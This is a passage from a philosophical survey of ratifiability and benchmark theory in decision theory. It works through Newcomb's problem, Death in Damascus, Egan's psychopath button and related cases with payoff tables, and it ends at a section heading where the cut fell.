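Skyrms doubts that this keeps causation out. To calculate V_X(Y), the agent must first divide the possibilities into states that its choice can't affect, and that takes causal judgement. An agent with such a list of states could simply follow causal decision theory.

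Jeffrey's own wording uses the probabilities an agent would have after finally deciding, which leaves a gap between deciding and acting. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen exploited that gap with the case of a prisoner whose clone faces the same choice. If the prisoner might still fail to carry out the decision, and the clone would probably fail in the same way, then what the prisoner does is evidence about what the clone does even after the prisoner has decided.

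Other philosophers added the test to causal decision theory instead. According to Schwarz, this was a popular response in the early 1980s to cases where that theory seemed to go wrong.

### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

| News the agent receives | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
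|---|---|---|
| It takes one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| It takes both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

An agent who learns that it is taking one box becomes confident that the opaque box contains the million, and would then rather take the extra $1,000 too, so taking one box fails the test. Taking both boxes passes, because an agent who learns that it is doing so expects to find little in the opaque box but still does better with both.

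In other cases no option is ratifiable. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper adapted an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus the day before. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book written weeks earlier on the basis of reliable predictions.

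If the book is right 90 per cent of the time, a man who learns that he is staying in Damascus gives himself a 10 per cent chance of surviving there and a 90 per cent chance in Aleppo. If he learns that he is going to Aleppo, the figures are reversed. Neither city is ratifiable, because once he learns that he has chosen it, he has a better chance of surviving in the other.

### The Psychopath Button

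Death in Damascus is symmetrical, so it isn't obvious that a theory should favour either city. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) describes a case in which one option looks better. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he doesn't want to die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

| Option | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
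|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that Paul would be 90 per cent sure he was a psychopath if he learned that he was pressing, and certain he wasn't one if he learned that he was refraining. Then:

- V_press(press) = 0.9 × (−90) + 0.1 × 10 = −80, while V_press(refrain) = 0.
- V_refrain(refrain) = 0, while V_refrain(press) = 10.

Neither option is ratifiable. Causal decision theory, applied to Paul's beliefs before he deliberates, recommends pressing. If he gives himself a 1 per cent chance of being a psychopath, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9.

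Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational, because Paul would be choosing the option he confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Some people don't share this intuition about Egan's other examples, but almost everyone seems to share it about the button. Pressing fails the ratifiability test, as it should, but so does refraining, because once Paul has decided to refrain, he is sure he could have pressed safely.

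Refraining still seems better, since Paul would regret it by only 10 and would regret pressing by 80. A pass-or-fail test doesn't capture this difference, but some later theories measure how badly an option fails. Other defenders of ratificationism have revised the test so that it recommends refraining, and Wedgwood designed benchmark theory partly to give the same verdict.

### The predictor as an opponent

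In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. If we treat the predictor as a player who wants to guess correctly, and its predictions are perfect, then X is ratifiable exactly when "the agent chooses X and the predictor foresees X" is a Nash equilibrium. The predictor can't do better because it has already guessed correctly, and the agent can't do better by switching while the prediction stays the same.

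Newcomb's problem has one such equilibrium and Death in Damascus has none. Skyrms also describes a "nice demon" that rewards the agent for choosing the option it predicted, with a prize of 1 for one option and 2 for the other. Both options are ratifiable, including the one with the smaller prize.

The likeness extends to games with several ordinary players. Skyrms proves that an agent who is sure it will maximise expected utility, and knows how it will break ties, must be sure of choosing something ratifiable. Suppose several trains of thought would lead the agent to choose X. X is the best option at the end of each, so it is also best on average across them. Learning only "I will choose X" means learning only that one of them will occur, so X is still best given that news, which makes it ratifiable.

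If every player is in this position and they all start with the same probabilities, they are in what the game theorist Robert Aumann called a correlated equilibrium. Each player, told privately what they will do, has no reason to do anything else. Aumann used the idea in 1987 without referring to the philosophical work on it.

This is probably the best argument for ratifiability, because it derives the test from an agent's confidence in its own rationality. It also shows that such confidence is impossible in Death in Damascus, where no option is ratifiable, so the man can't both be sure that he will maximise expected utility and know how he would break a tie.

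### A filter without a ranking

The test sorts options into those that pass and those that fail, but it doesn't rank the options within either group. Both options in the nice demon case pass, although one pays twice as much as the other, and both of Paul's options fail, although one looks far worse.

Used as a filter, the test satisfies contraction consistency as long as the conditional probabilities stay the same when the menu changes. If V_A(A) is at least as high as V_A(Y) for every Y on a large menu, it is at least as high for every Y on any smaller menu that contains A. An option therefore passes on a large menu exactly when it passes against each of the others separately. The assumption about probabilities is safe with a perfect predictor. With a fallible one, removing an option may also remove one of the predictor's possible mistakes, which makes the others more likely.

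Pairwise cycles are still possible. Suppose a perfect predictor puts 1 in the box it expects the agent to take, 2 in another and nothing in the third. The 2 goes in the blue box if the predictor expects red, in the red box if it expects green, and in the green box if it expects blue. The boxes are filled by the same rule when only two of them are on offer. Only red passes when the choice is between red and green, only green passes between green and blue, and only blue passes between blue and red.

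When all three boxes are available, none is ratifiable, so the agent may not choose any of them. This is the exception Gallow allows, in which a pairwise cycle doesn't violate contraction consistency.

### Choosing the best of the ratifiable options

When several options are ratifiable, choosing the one with the highest V_X(X) seems natural, though this rule is menu-dependent even with fixed conditional probabilities. An agent who follows it would take the prize of 2 when facing the nice demon.

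Suppose the predictor is perfect and the payoffs are as follows.

| Option | Predictor foresees A | Predictor foresees B | Predictor foresees C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 11 | 0 | 0 |

When A and B are the only options, both are ratifiable. If the agent learns it is choosing A, it expects 10 from A and nothing from B. If it learns it is choosing B, it expects 5 from B and nothing from A. Choosing A yields more, so the agent chooses A.

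When C is added, an agent who learns that it is choosing A would expect 11 from C, so A is no longer ratifiable. C isn't ratifiable either, because an agent who learns that it is choosing C expects 0 from C, 5 from A and 10 from B. B is still ratifiable, so the agent chooses B and receives 5 instead of 10. Like Morgenbesser's diner, it has switched from one old option to another because of a new one that it doesn't want. The agent never chooses C from a menu that includes A or B. Between B and C it chooses B, and between A and C neither option is ratifiable.

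Adding C changes the choice because C is the best option in the state where the predictor foresees A. The same kind of decoy can change the choice under minimax regret. As with minimax regret, a dominated decoy wouldn't work here. If an option already on the menu did at least as well as C in every state, it would already have made A unratifiable whenever C could.

A defender could say that C gives the agent a reason to give up A, since an agent who has settled on A can expect to gain 1 by switching to C. But an agent who switched would become confident that the predictor had foreseen C, and would then want to switch again. C therefore rules out A without being an acceptable choice itself, and it is hard to see why such an option should halve the agent's payoff.

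### Deliberating to an equilibrium

The remaining problem is what to do when no option is ratifiable. Schwarz points out that an agent who keeps track of its own deliberation can't simply settle on pressing or refraining in the button case, because the more it leans towards one option, the better the other looks.

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) starts from the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Arntzenius calls this "Piaf's maxim", after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien". Building on work by Skyrms, he suggests that Paul should change his mind gradually. When pressing looks better, Paul becomes slightly more confident that he will press. That makes him slightly more confident that he is a psychopath, so he recalculates. He repeats this until he has no reason to adjust further.

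With the payoffs above, pressing and refraining are equally good when Paul gives himself a 10 per cent chance of being a psychopath, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. He has that belief, and so is in equilibrium, when his probability of pressing is 1/9, since 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.1. Arntzenius uses a fixed-point theorem to show that an equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many options and states and the agent adjusts its beliefs continuously. If there are several equilibria, the agent should be in the one with the highest expected utility.

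The theory specifies how confident Paul should be that he will press, but not whether he should press, which Arntzenius admits is odd. The more familiar idea is to use a random device to choose. In Death in Damascus, tossing a fair coin is ratifiable if Death can't predict how it will land. But most people don't have such a device in their heads, and we can easily change the example so that Death notices anyone who tosses a coin and comes to find them.

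Plommer's *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) argues that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly. The menu-dependent example gives some reason for suspicion. With A, B and C available, the best equilibrium gives A a probability of 5/6 and C a probability of 1/6. A and C then each have an expected value of about 9.2, against 1.7 for B. This is better than switching to B, because the agent will probably still choose A. But the agent may also choose C, which seems to be worth 9.2 even though an agent who takes it always gets nothing.

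James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, also thinks that the agent should deliberate until it reaches an equilibrium, but his reason is that an agent should use all the relevant information it can get for free, including information about its own inclinations. At the equilibrium the remaining options tie, and the agent may pick any of them.

The demand to use free information is open to question, because looking at evidence can itself be a bad sign about the state of the world. Causal and evidential theorists may then have to advise against looking. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) argues in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* that a minimal form of ratificationism does better in such cases.

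Joyce rejects Piaf's maxim. He holds that an agent can rationally make a choice it knows it will regret, and this seems right when the agent knows it would regret every available choice. Paul is in that position at the equilibrium. If he picks pressing, he will become confident that he is a psychopath and wish he had refrained. If he picks refraining, he will wish he had pressed. It is harder to accept that Paul may press. The two options tie only according to the beliefs he has before he picks, and he knows that he will think those beliefs badly mistaken as soon as he picks pressing.

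### Acting on present beliefs

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks causal decision theory needs neither a ratifiability test nor a requirement to reach equilibrium. The theory recommends whatever is best given the agent's beliefs at the time. If deliberation changes those beliefs, the recommendation changes too.

Armendt uses this to answer another of Egan's examples. Mary is thinking of shooting her rival. She is a good shot, but she knows that most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that also ruins their aim. While Mary thinks she probably won't shoot, she thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion, and causal decision theory recommends shooting. Once she is inclined to shoot, she has reason to think she would miss, and the theory recommends refraining. Armendt argues that Egan's objection applies the early recommendation to Mary's later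 beliefs. The intuition that only refraining is rational comes from stopping the deliberation after this one step. If Mary continued deliberating, her inclination to refrain would be evidence that she had no lesion, and shooting would look good again.

Real deliberation takes time and effort, so an agent may reasonably act before reaching an equilibrium. The equilibrium can also be hard to calculate. Armendt therefore recommends that anyone who recognises a problem of this kind simply pick one of the options that would tie. Joyce and Arntzenius could accept the same advice.

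This is a consistent defence of causal decision theory, but it gives no uniquely right answer in Egan's cases, because whether Paul should press depends on when he stops thinking. Someone convinced that Paul should refrain will probably see that as a reason to look for another theory.

### Risk aversion

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, suggests that some of these intuitions are really about risk. In a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the boxes. It put all the money in B if it predicted the agent would take A, all of it in A if it predicted B, and $50 in each if it predicted the envelope.

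The expected values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more. An ordinary causal decision theorist therefore never takes the envelope, although people who take a box usually get nothing. The ratifiability test doesn't distinguish between the three options, because they all fail it. Spencer and Wells think the agent should take the envelope.

Solomon applies a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. The agent values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. Suppose the agent squares the probabilities, and thinks the Frustrater has a 50 per cent chance of having foreseen the envelope and a 25 per cent chance of having foreseen each box. Box A then has a 75 per cent chance of paying at least $50 and a 25 per cent chance of paying $100. Its value is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25²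 = $31.25, and box B's is the same, so the agent takes the envelope.

If the Frustrater is right 90 per cent of the time, this agent reaches an equilibrium at which it is about 85 per cent sure of taking the envelope. But risk aversion doesn't make the envelope ratifiable, because an agent who learned that it was taking the envelope would value each box at about $45.

In the button case, risk aversion can make refraining ratifiable. In Solomon's version, dying is worth −1,000, a world without psychopaths is worth 100, and Paul still gives himself a 5 per cent chance of being a psychopath if he refrains. Pressing then has an expected value of 45, but it is worth −7.25 to an agent who squares the probabilities. The result depends on Paul's remaining doubt. In the earlier version, refraining makes him certain that he isn't a psychopath. Pressing then looks like a sure gain of 10, so even the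 most cautious agent would regret refraining.

Solomon doesn't take a position on whether this kind of risk aversion is rational. If it is, causal theorists can build it into their theory. If it isn't, they can dismiss the intuition about the envelope as the same mistake people make in the Allais paradox.

Neither reply helps with a case by Arif Ahmed, which adds a third option to Death in Damascus. The man can let a fair coin choose his city, and Death can't predict the result. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously use the coin. But at the equilibrium of deliberation, each city also seems to offer a 50 per cent chance of survival, so even a risk-averse causal theorist is indifferent. Solomon accepts this because the city where Death is due is already settled, so the coin is as likely to make the man's position worse as better. That is hard to accept, because the book records that nearly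 everyone who chooses a city for himself dies, while half of those who toss the coin survive.

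## Benchmark theory: measuring an option against the others in each state

Whatever Paul decides about the psychopath button, his decision will make the other option look better. But he would have far more to regret if he pressed, a difference the ratifiability test leaves out. Benchmark theory includes it by measuring how much better or worse an option is than the others in each state.

### Comparing options within a state

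Wedgwood takes the theory's main principle from *The Lord of the Rings*. When Frodo wishes that Sauron had not returned in his lifetime, Gandalf replies that all they have to decide is "what to do with the time that is given us". Wedgwood identifies this "time" with the state. Some states are much nicer than others, and the agent may naturally wish for a nice one, but it can't control which one it is in. Its decision should depend on how the options compare with each other within the same state.

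Evidential decision theory violates this principle in Newcomb's problem, because it favours taking one box by comparing $1 million in one state with $1,000 in the other. Causal decision theory satisfies it, because its ranking depends only on differences between the options' payoffs within each state. Wedgwood objects that causal decision theory uses the agent's present probabilities instead of probabilities conditional on the agent's choice.

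Wedgwood's argument for conditional probabilities begins with belief. A man might have excellent evidence that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it is. He still shouldn't believe the combined claim, because it would stop being true as soon as he believed it. Wedgwood concludes that the probability that a belief is true, given that one holds it, should guide belief, and that choices work the same way.

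The analogy is imperfect because the man's belief makes the claim false, but pressing the button doesn't make Paul a psychopath. A causal theorist can agree that people should consider what their beliefs and choices would cause, but deny that they should consider what those choices merely indicate. Wedgwood rejects this causal reading of the example on the technical ground that the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I believed it, it would be true" need not fit together as probabilities should. The button case itself probably supports using conditional probabilities better than the analogy does.

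The resulting formula is:

Score(X) = Σ P(s given X) × [v(X, s) − b(s)]

Here b(s) is the average value of the options in state s. This formula differs from the one that reduced to expected utility only by adding "given X". The benchmark no longer cancels, because b(s) can now have different weights for different options.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the benchmark is $1,000,500 if the million is there and $500 if it isn't. Taking one box pays $500 less than the benchmark in either state, and taking both pays $500 more. The scores are therefore −500 and +500, so the agent takes both boxes.

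Suppose that pressing the button would convince Paul that he is a psychopath and refraining would convince him that he isn't. The benchmark is −45 if he is a psychopath and 5 if he isn't.

| Option | If Paul is a psychopath | If he is not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −45 | +5 | −45 |
| Refrain | +45 | −5 | −5 |

Both scores are negative, but refraining wins, as Egan thought it should.

With two options, the score of X is (V_X(X) − V_X(Y))/2, which is half of X's expected lead over Y given that the agent chose X. A ratifiable option scores zero or more, and an unratifiable one scores less than zero. So if only one option is ratifiable, the agent chooses it, and if neither is, the agent chooses the one with the smaller expected loss. This is regret theory with proportional weighting, except that it uses conditional probabilities.

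### Best, worst or average

The benchmark could also be the best value in each state, which makes an option's score the negative of its expected regret. Using the worst value instead gives a measure Wedgwood calls "relief". He rejects both benchmarks because each ignores something that seems to matter.

Relief is a problem in the button case because Paul will be sure that whichever option he chooses is the worse one. Both options therefore have a relief of zero, even though one is worse by 90 and the other by 10. Regret is a problem when each option would be the better one if chosen. The nice demon of the previous section gives a prize of 1 for one option and 2 for the other, provided that it predicted the choice. If its predictions are perfect, the agent expects no regret either way, so a rule that minimises expected regret ranks the two options equally.

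| Benchmark | Press | Refrain | Smaller prize | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value | −90 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | −45 | −5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The average avoids both ties, but so does any other point strictly between the worst value and the best, such as a third of the way up. These cases therefore rule out the two extremes but don't show that the midpoint is the right choice. Wedgwood calls the midpoint the "neutral" setting, which makes it a reasonable starting point but is only a weak argument for it. The choice starts to matter once there are three options.

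### A cycle among three boxes

Wedgwood shows that the theory can produce a pairwise cycle. The agent may take one of three boxes, with these contents in dollars:

| Box | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 900 |
| B | 2,000 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1,800 |

Choosing A or B gives state 2 a probability of 90 per cent, and choosing C gives state 1 a probability of 90 per cent. When only A and B are available, the benchmark is 1,000 in state 1 and 450 in state 2. A is 1,000 below the benchmark in state 1 and 450 above it in state 2, so A scores 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 450 = 305. The other scores are calculated the same way.

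| Menu | Benchmark in states 1 and 2 | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,000 and 450 | A 305, B −305 | A |
| B and C | 1,000 and 900 | B −710, C −810 | B |
| A and C | 0 and 1,350 | A −405, C 45 | C |
| All three | 667 and 900 | A −67, B −677, C −510 | A |

The agent takes C when the choice is between A and C, but switches to A when B is also available. Adding B raises the benchmark in state 1, which choosing C indicates, and lowers it in state 2, which choosing A indicates. Both changes favour A over C, although C contains at least as much as A in each state.

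Whether A wins depends on the benchmark, however. A always beats B by 610, because the two boxes indicate the same states and so the benchmark cancels out. But C beats A if the benchmark is more than 787.50 higher in state 2 than in state 1. With averages, the difference is only 233, so A wins. If the benchmark is instead the middle value in each state, it is 0 in state 1 and 900 in state 2, and C wins with 90, against 0 for A and −610 for B. Under either benchmark, the box chosen from all three would lose to another if those were the only two options, since A loses to C and C loses to B.

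The cycle doesn't depend on one box being at least as good as another in both states. In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes three boxes, none of which is at least as good as another in every state. The first box holds $150 if a predictor foresaw the second, the second holds $100 if it foresaw the third, and the third holds $50 if it foresaw the first. Otherwise they are empty. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time and makes each of the two possible mistakes 10 per cent of the time. These probabilities stay the same when only two boxes are on offer.

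| Boxes available | Scores |
|---|---|
| First and second | First 2.5, second −55 |
| Second and third | Second 2.5, third −37.5 |
| Third and first | Third −5, first −12.5 |

In pairwise comparisons, the first box beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. When all three boxes are available, benchmark theory recommends the first, which scores −6.7, while the others score −35 and −28.3. Gallow regards such cyclic preferences as irrational.

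### A separate ranking for each situation

Wedgwood doesn't think the cycle casts doubt on the theory. Like Sen, he accepts menu dependence, and he always meant the ranking to be relative to the agent's situation. To choose, an agent needs only a ranking of its current options, and benchmark theory always supplies one.

Sen's polite guest leaves the last apple out of good manners, but the person choosing among boxes wants money and knows what each box contains in each state. It is hard to name an aim that would make it sensible to take A over C because B is also available. Sen's argument shows that menu dependence need not be a mistake, so contraction consistency is not a law of logic. But it gives no reason for this particular reversal, and the only reason available is that benchmark theory recommends it.

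In *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, Schwarz agrees with Wedgwood that adding an option can sometimes change how the old ones rank. He objects that, under benchmark theory, new options also change the ranking in many cases where they clearly shouldn't.

### How a bad option can change the choice

Suppose that Paul has a third option, X, which is terrible if he is a psychopath and rather bad if he isn't.

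| Option | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |
| X | −210 | −10 |
| Benchmark | −100 | 0 |

Pressing still convinces Paul that he is a psychopath, but −90 is now 10 above the benchmark. Refraining convinces him that he isn't one, and 0 is exactly at the benchmark. So benchmark theory implies that Paul should press the button and die, because an even worse option was available to him.

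Adding X lowers the benchmark by 55 in the state that pressing indicates and by only 5 in the state that refraining indicates. More generally, if one option makes some state more likely than another option does, anybody who controls the menu can put the first option ahead of the second by adding a decoy that is bad enough in that state, so long as the decoy doesn't alter the conditional probabilities. The decoy can be the worst option in every state and still have this effect, whereas under minimax regret a decoy has no effect unless it is the best option in some state.

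Newcomb's problem already contains a decoy of this kind, because the agent can presumably walk away with nothing. Counting that as a third option lowers the benchmark to $667,000 if the million is there and to $333 if it isn't. With a perfect predictor, taking one box now scores 333,000 and taking both scores 667. Benchmark theory therefore recommends taking one box, the choice it was meant to rule out.

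Wedgwood recognizes that an agent could always do countless dreadful things, such as giving all its money to the politician it most despises, and he agrees that their mere availability shouldn't affect a rational choice. His example has two boxes. If a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take the left box, it put $100 in the left box and $120 in the right. If it foresaw that the agent would take the right box, it put $1,000 in the left and $500 in the right. Taking the left box scores −10 and taking the right scores −250, so the agent takes the left. Wedgwood finds this acceptable, though he reports that many of the philosophers he asked did not.

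Adding two empty boxes reverses this result. The benchmark falls to $55 in one state and $375 in the other, and the scores become 45 for the left box and 125 for the right. As the number of empty boxes grows, the benchmark approaches zero in both states and the scores approach the evidential values of 100 and 500. An agent who takes every worthless option into account therefore ends up following evidential decision theory, and the within-state comparison that motivated benchmark theory has almost no influence.

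Schwarz also describes a case in which the theory recommends a dominated option. The agent can press a red button, a green button or neither. In another room, the agent's duplicate faces the same choice and will almost certainly choose the same option.

| Option | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |
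| Benchmark | $40 | $30 | $100 |

Since the twin's choice will match the agent's, pressing red scores 5 − 40 = −35, pressing green scores 0 − 30 = −30 and pressing neither scores 60 − 100 = −40. The theory therefore recommends green. But whatever the twin does, green pays less than the certain $60 from pressing neither button.

If the benchmark were the best value in each state, a dominated option would not affect how the others rank, because it is not the only best option in any state. But the tie between the nice demon's two prizes would return, and the theory could still recommend a dominated option, as a case below shows.

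### Removing options before the comparison

Wedgwood's solution is to calculate the benchmark only from options that deserve to be taken seriously. He excludes dominated options and those the agent is almost certain it will never choose.

The first of these conditions doesn't help much. Schwarz points out that we can stipulate that Paul isn't certain he will avoid X. Nor can we assume that an agent is certain to avoid every irrational option, because then it would need no theory to tell it which options those are. The condition also makes the recommendation depend on what the agent expects itself to do. If Paul is sure he won't choose X, he should refrain, but if he has a slight tendency towards X, he should press. Causal decision theory's treatment of the button looked unsatisfactory partly because it depended on such expectations.

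Excluding dominated options does deal with X, walking away, the empty boxes and the green button, but the result in the green button case is still strange. Once green is excluded, pressing red scores −27.5 and pressing neither button scores −70, so the agent presses red and almost certainly gets $5 instead of the guaranteed $60.

Another objection is that the exclusion, rather than the comparison with a benchmark, settles Newcomb's problem. Taking one box is dominated, so taking both is the only option left to compare, as Schwarz observes. Evidential decision theory would give the same answer if it used the same exclusion. Podgorski, in *Tournament Decision Theory*, therefore calls the rule ad hoc and thinks it gets things backwards. People can ignore insane options because a reasonable way of deciding would never select them or let them influence the choice, but benchmark theory has to remove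 them because it might otherwise do either.

Wedgwood denies that the rule is ad hoc. A dominated option does worse than the option that dominates it wherever the benchmark lies and whatever the probabilities, provided none of them is zero, so the theory has a reason to rank it lower when the two are compared. But ranking below one other option doesn't normally disqualify an option, since every option in a cycle ranks below another. It is unclear why ranking lower regardless of the benchmark and the probabilities should also remove an option from the benchmark.

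Wedgwood's version of the rule also removes options that are never better than some alternative and only sometimes worse. Game theorists are usually more cautious about removing these. Suppose three friends each vote for a restaurant that none of them likes, each knowing that the other two will do the same. Voting for a better restaurant would be at least as good for each of them in every case and better in some. But no one can change the outcome alone, so the votes form a Nash equilibrium, and it isn't obvious that any of the friends is making a mistake.

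The rule causes problems even in Wedgwood's own three-box example. Box A contains the same as C in state 1 and less in state 2, so it is dominated, and the rule requires removing it from the full menu. The agent then chooses between B and C and takes B. If we add one dollar to A in state 1, A is no longer dominated, and the agent takes A. Removing only options that are worse in every state would keep A on the original menu, but the theory would then recommend A over C, even though C is never worse than A.

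Wedgwood also suggests a more complicated procedure. After removing the options not worth taking seriously, the agent tries every benchmark that is the average of some of the remaining options. The agent then removes any option that isn't best under any of these benchmarks, and repeats the process until no more options can be removed. The remaining options are all rational. This procedure gives two further answers for the three boxes.

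| Procedure | A is empty in state 1 | A holds $1 in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the serious options | B | A |
| Repeated removal | B or C | C |

Wedgwood says that finding the best version of the theory will take more work. Until then, the theory has no settled verdict on the example he uses to explain it.

The dollar in box A illustrates a general weakness of the exclusion rule. A critic can avoid the rule by making the excluded option slightly better in one state, a point that Schwarz and Podgorski both credit to Briggs. In *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, Briggs (2010) treats decision rules as ways for an agent's possible future selves to vote, and argues that every such rule has counterexamples.

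Podgorski's example returns to the man avoiding Death, whose predictions are now practically infallible. The man would rather die at home in Aleppo than in Damascus. He could also flee to Babylon. Death has relatives in every city, and they are planning a reunion in Babylon. If the man goes there, they will kill him even if Death is elsewhere. If Death predicts that he will go to Babylon, one of the relatives will notice him wherever he is and hand him over.

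| Option | Death foresees Aleppo | Death foresees Damascus | Death foresees Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Aleppo scores about −266, Damascus −366 and Babylon 0. Babylon is dominated, so Wedgwood would remove it, and the man would stay in Aleppo. But if the last payoff for Babylon rises to −0.99, Babylon is no longer dominated and wins easily. An improvement about as important as one fewer mosquito bite turns an option too foolish to consider into the only rational one. Repeated removal doesn't solve the problem either, because it leaves all three cities as options.

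Babylon does well because choosing it indicates that the man is doomed wherever he goes. When every option is about equally bad, none falls far below the benchmark, so he has almost nothing to regret. Babylon still comes out best if the benchmark is the best value instead of the average, with scores of −900 for Aleppo, −1,100 for Damascus and 0 for Babylon. This suggests that the problem comes from combining Gandalf's principle with conditional probabilities, and not just from taking an average. Under the principle, the man should not care whether he is in a nice state or a nasty one, and with conditional probabilities he can avoid regret by choosing the option that indicates the nasty one.

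### Objections that don't need a foolish option

In Schwarz's second case with red and green buttons, no option is dominated or nearly dominated. The twin again makes the same choice as the agent.

| Option | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Green | $0 | $10 | −$40 |
| Neither | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| Benchmark | $5 | $5 | −$10 |

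Red and green each score 5, and pressing neither scores 10. Benchmark theory therefore recommends pressing neither, which pays nothing, although either button would almost certainly have paid $10. Unlike red and green, pressing neither is not ratifiable, because an agent who learned that it was pressing neither would expect $10 from red. Pressing neither scores highest only because green would have cost $40 in the state that this choice indicates, which lowers the benchmark there to −$10.

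Another objection applies even with two options. Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 100 to Paul instead of 10, provided that he isn't one. Pressing still scores −45, but refraining now scores −50, so Paul should press under benchmark theory. Schwarz doesn't share the intuition that pressing is definitely wrong in the original case. But as far as he can imagine having it, he thinks it comes from pressing being practically certain to kill Paul, which is still true in the new case.

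A benchmark theorist can consistently accept this result. Paul expects pressing to leave him 90 worse off than refraining would have, and refraining to leave him 100 worse off than pressing would have, so pressing is now the smaller mistake. But accepting the result weakens the original argument for the theory. If people condemn pressing because Paul will die, and not because he would have more to regret, then the button case supports evidential decision theory at least as well as it supports benchmark theory.

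Podgorski discusses another two-option case, whose structure the philosopher Bassett had used against benchmark theory in 2015. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take box A, it put $10,000 in A and nothing in B. If it expected the agent to take B, it put $1,000 in B and nothing in A, and it also paid $1 million into the agent's bank account yesterday.

| Option | Predictor foresaw A | Predictor foresaw B |
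|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| B | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Taking A scores about 5,000 and taking B about 500, so benchmark theory recommends A. Evidential decision theory recommends B, because people who take B are usually millionaires. What causal decision theory recommends depends on which option the agent already expects to take. Bassett thinks both options are rational, since each would be the right one if the agent took it.

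Podgorski doesn't consider this a serious problem for preferring A. The million is either already in the account or not, and anyone who insists on B seems to be choosing it for the good news. He also mentions that one could accommodate Bassett's judgement by permitting both options whenever both are ratifiable, and comparing their margins only when neither is. But that rule would also permit taking the nice demon's smaller prize, and Wedgwood used the average partly to avoid indifference between those prizes.

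## Degrees of ratifiability, pairwise contests and the limits of comparative rules

Most objections to benchmark theory involve a third option, which moves the benchmark and so changes how the other two compare. Several philosophers have therefore kept the theory's way of comparing two options and looked for another way to handle choices among three or more.

### How badly each option fails

The philosopher David James Barnett put the two-option comparison in its simplest form in *Graded Ratifiability* (2022). Instead of a pass or a fail, Barnett gives each option a degree of ratifiability, which in a choice between X and Y is:

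Degree of X = V_X(X) − V_X(Y)

The degree of ratifiability of option X relative to option Y is how much better the agent expects X to be than Y once it learns that it has chosen X. The agent should choose the option with the higher degree, even if both degrees are negative.

Take the man who would rather die at home in Aleppo than in Damascus, with Death's predictions again practically infallible.

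| Option | Death foresees Aleppo | Death foresees Damascus | Degree of ratifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 − 1,000 = −900 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 0 − 1,100 = −1,100 |

Whichever city he chooses, he will wish he had chosen the other, but he will lose less by his mistake if he stays. Causal decision theory allows him to stay only if he is at most 55 per cent sure that he will stay. If he deliberates until he reaches an equilibrium, he ends up 55 per cent sure of staying and may pick either city.

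With two options, the degree is twice the benchmark score, so this rule agrees with benchmark theory, as Gallow credits Barnett with showing.

The rule is also closer to causal decision theory than it looks. X has the higher degree when V_X(X) − V_X(Y) is greater than V_Y(Y) − V_Y(X), and moving the terms around gives:

V_X(X) + V_Y(X) > V_X(Y) + V_Y(Y)

If we divide both sides by two, the left is the expected value of X and the right is the expected value of Y for an agent who thinks it is equally likely to choose either. Barnett's rule therefore gives the same verdict as causal decision theory would for someone with no idea which of the two options they will choose. For the man in Aleppo, staying is then worth 600 and leaving 500, whatever he actually expects to do.

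Pruss (2025), in *More decision theory stuff*, arrived at the same rule independently by considering a case with a small fee. A nearly perfect predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to take, and taking box A costs $10. If 75 per cent of people like the agent take box A, the money is probably there, so causal decision theory recommends paying the fee. But the agent will almost certainly get the $100 either way, so paying seems pointless. A's degree of ratifiability is 90 and B's is 110, so the rule recommends B. Evidential decision theory also recommends B, but in Newcomb's problem it recommends taking one box, whereas Pruss's rule recommends taking both, because the degree of ratifiability is +1,000 for taking both and −1,000 for taking one.

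Pruss called the rule "gerrymandered" and didn't know how to extend it to three or more options. He later found that Barnett had already proposed it, but he was still dissatisfied with it.

### Why adding up the values fails

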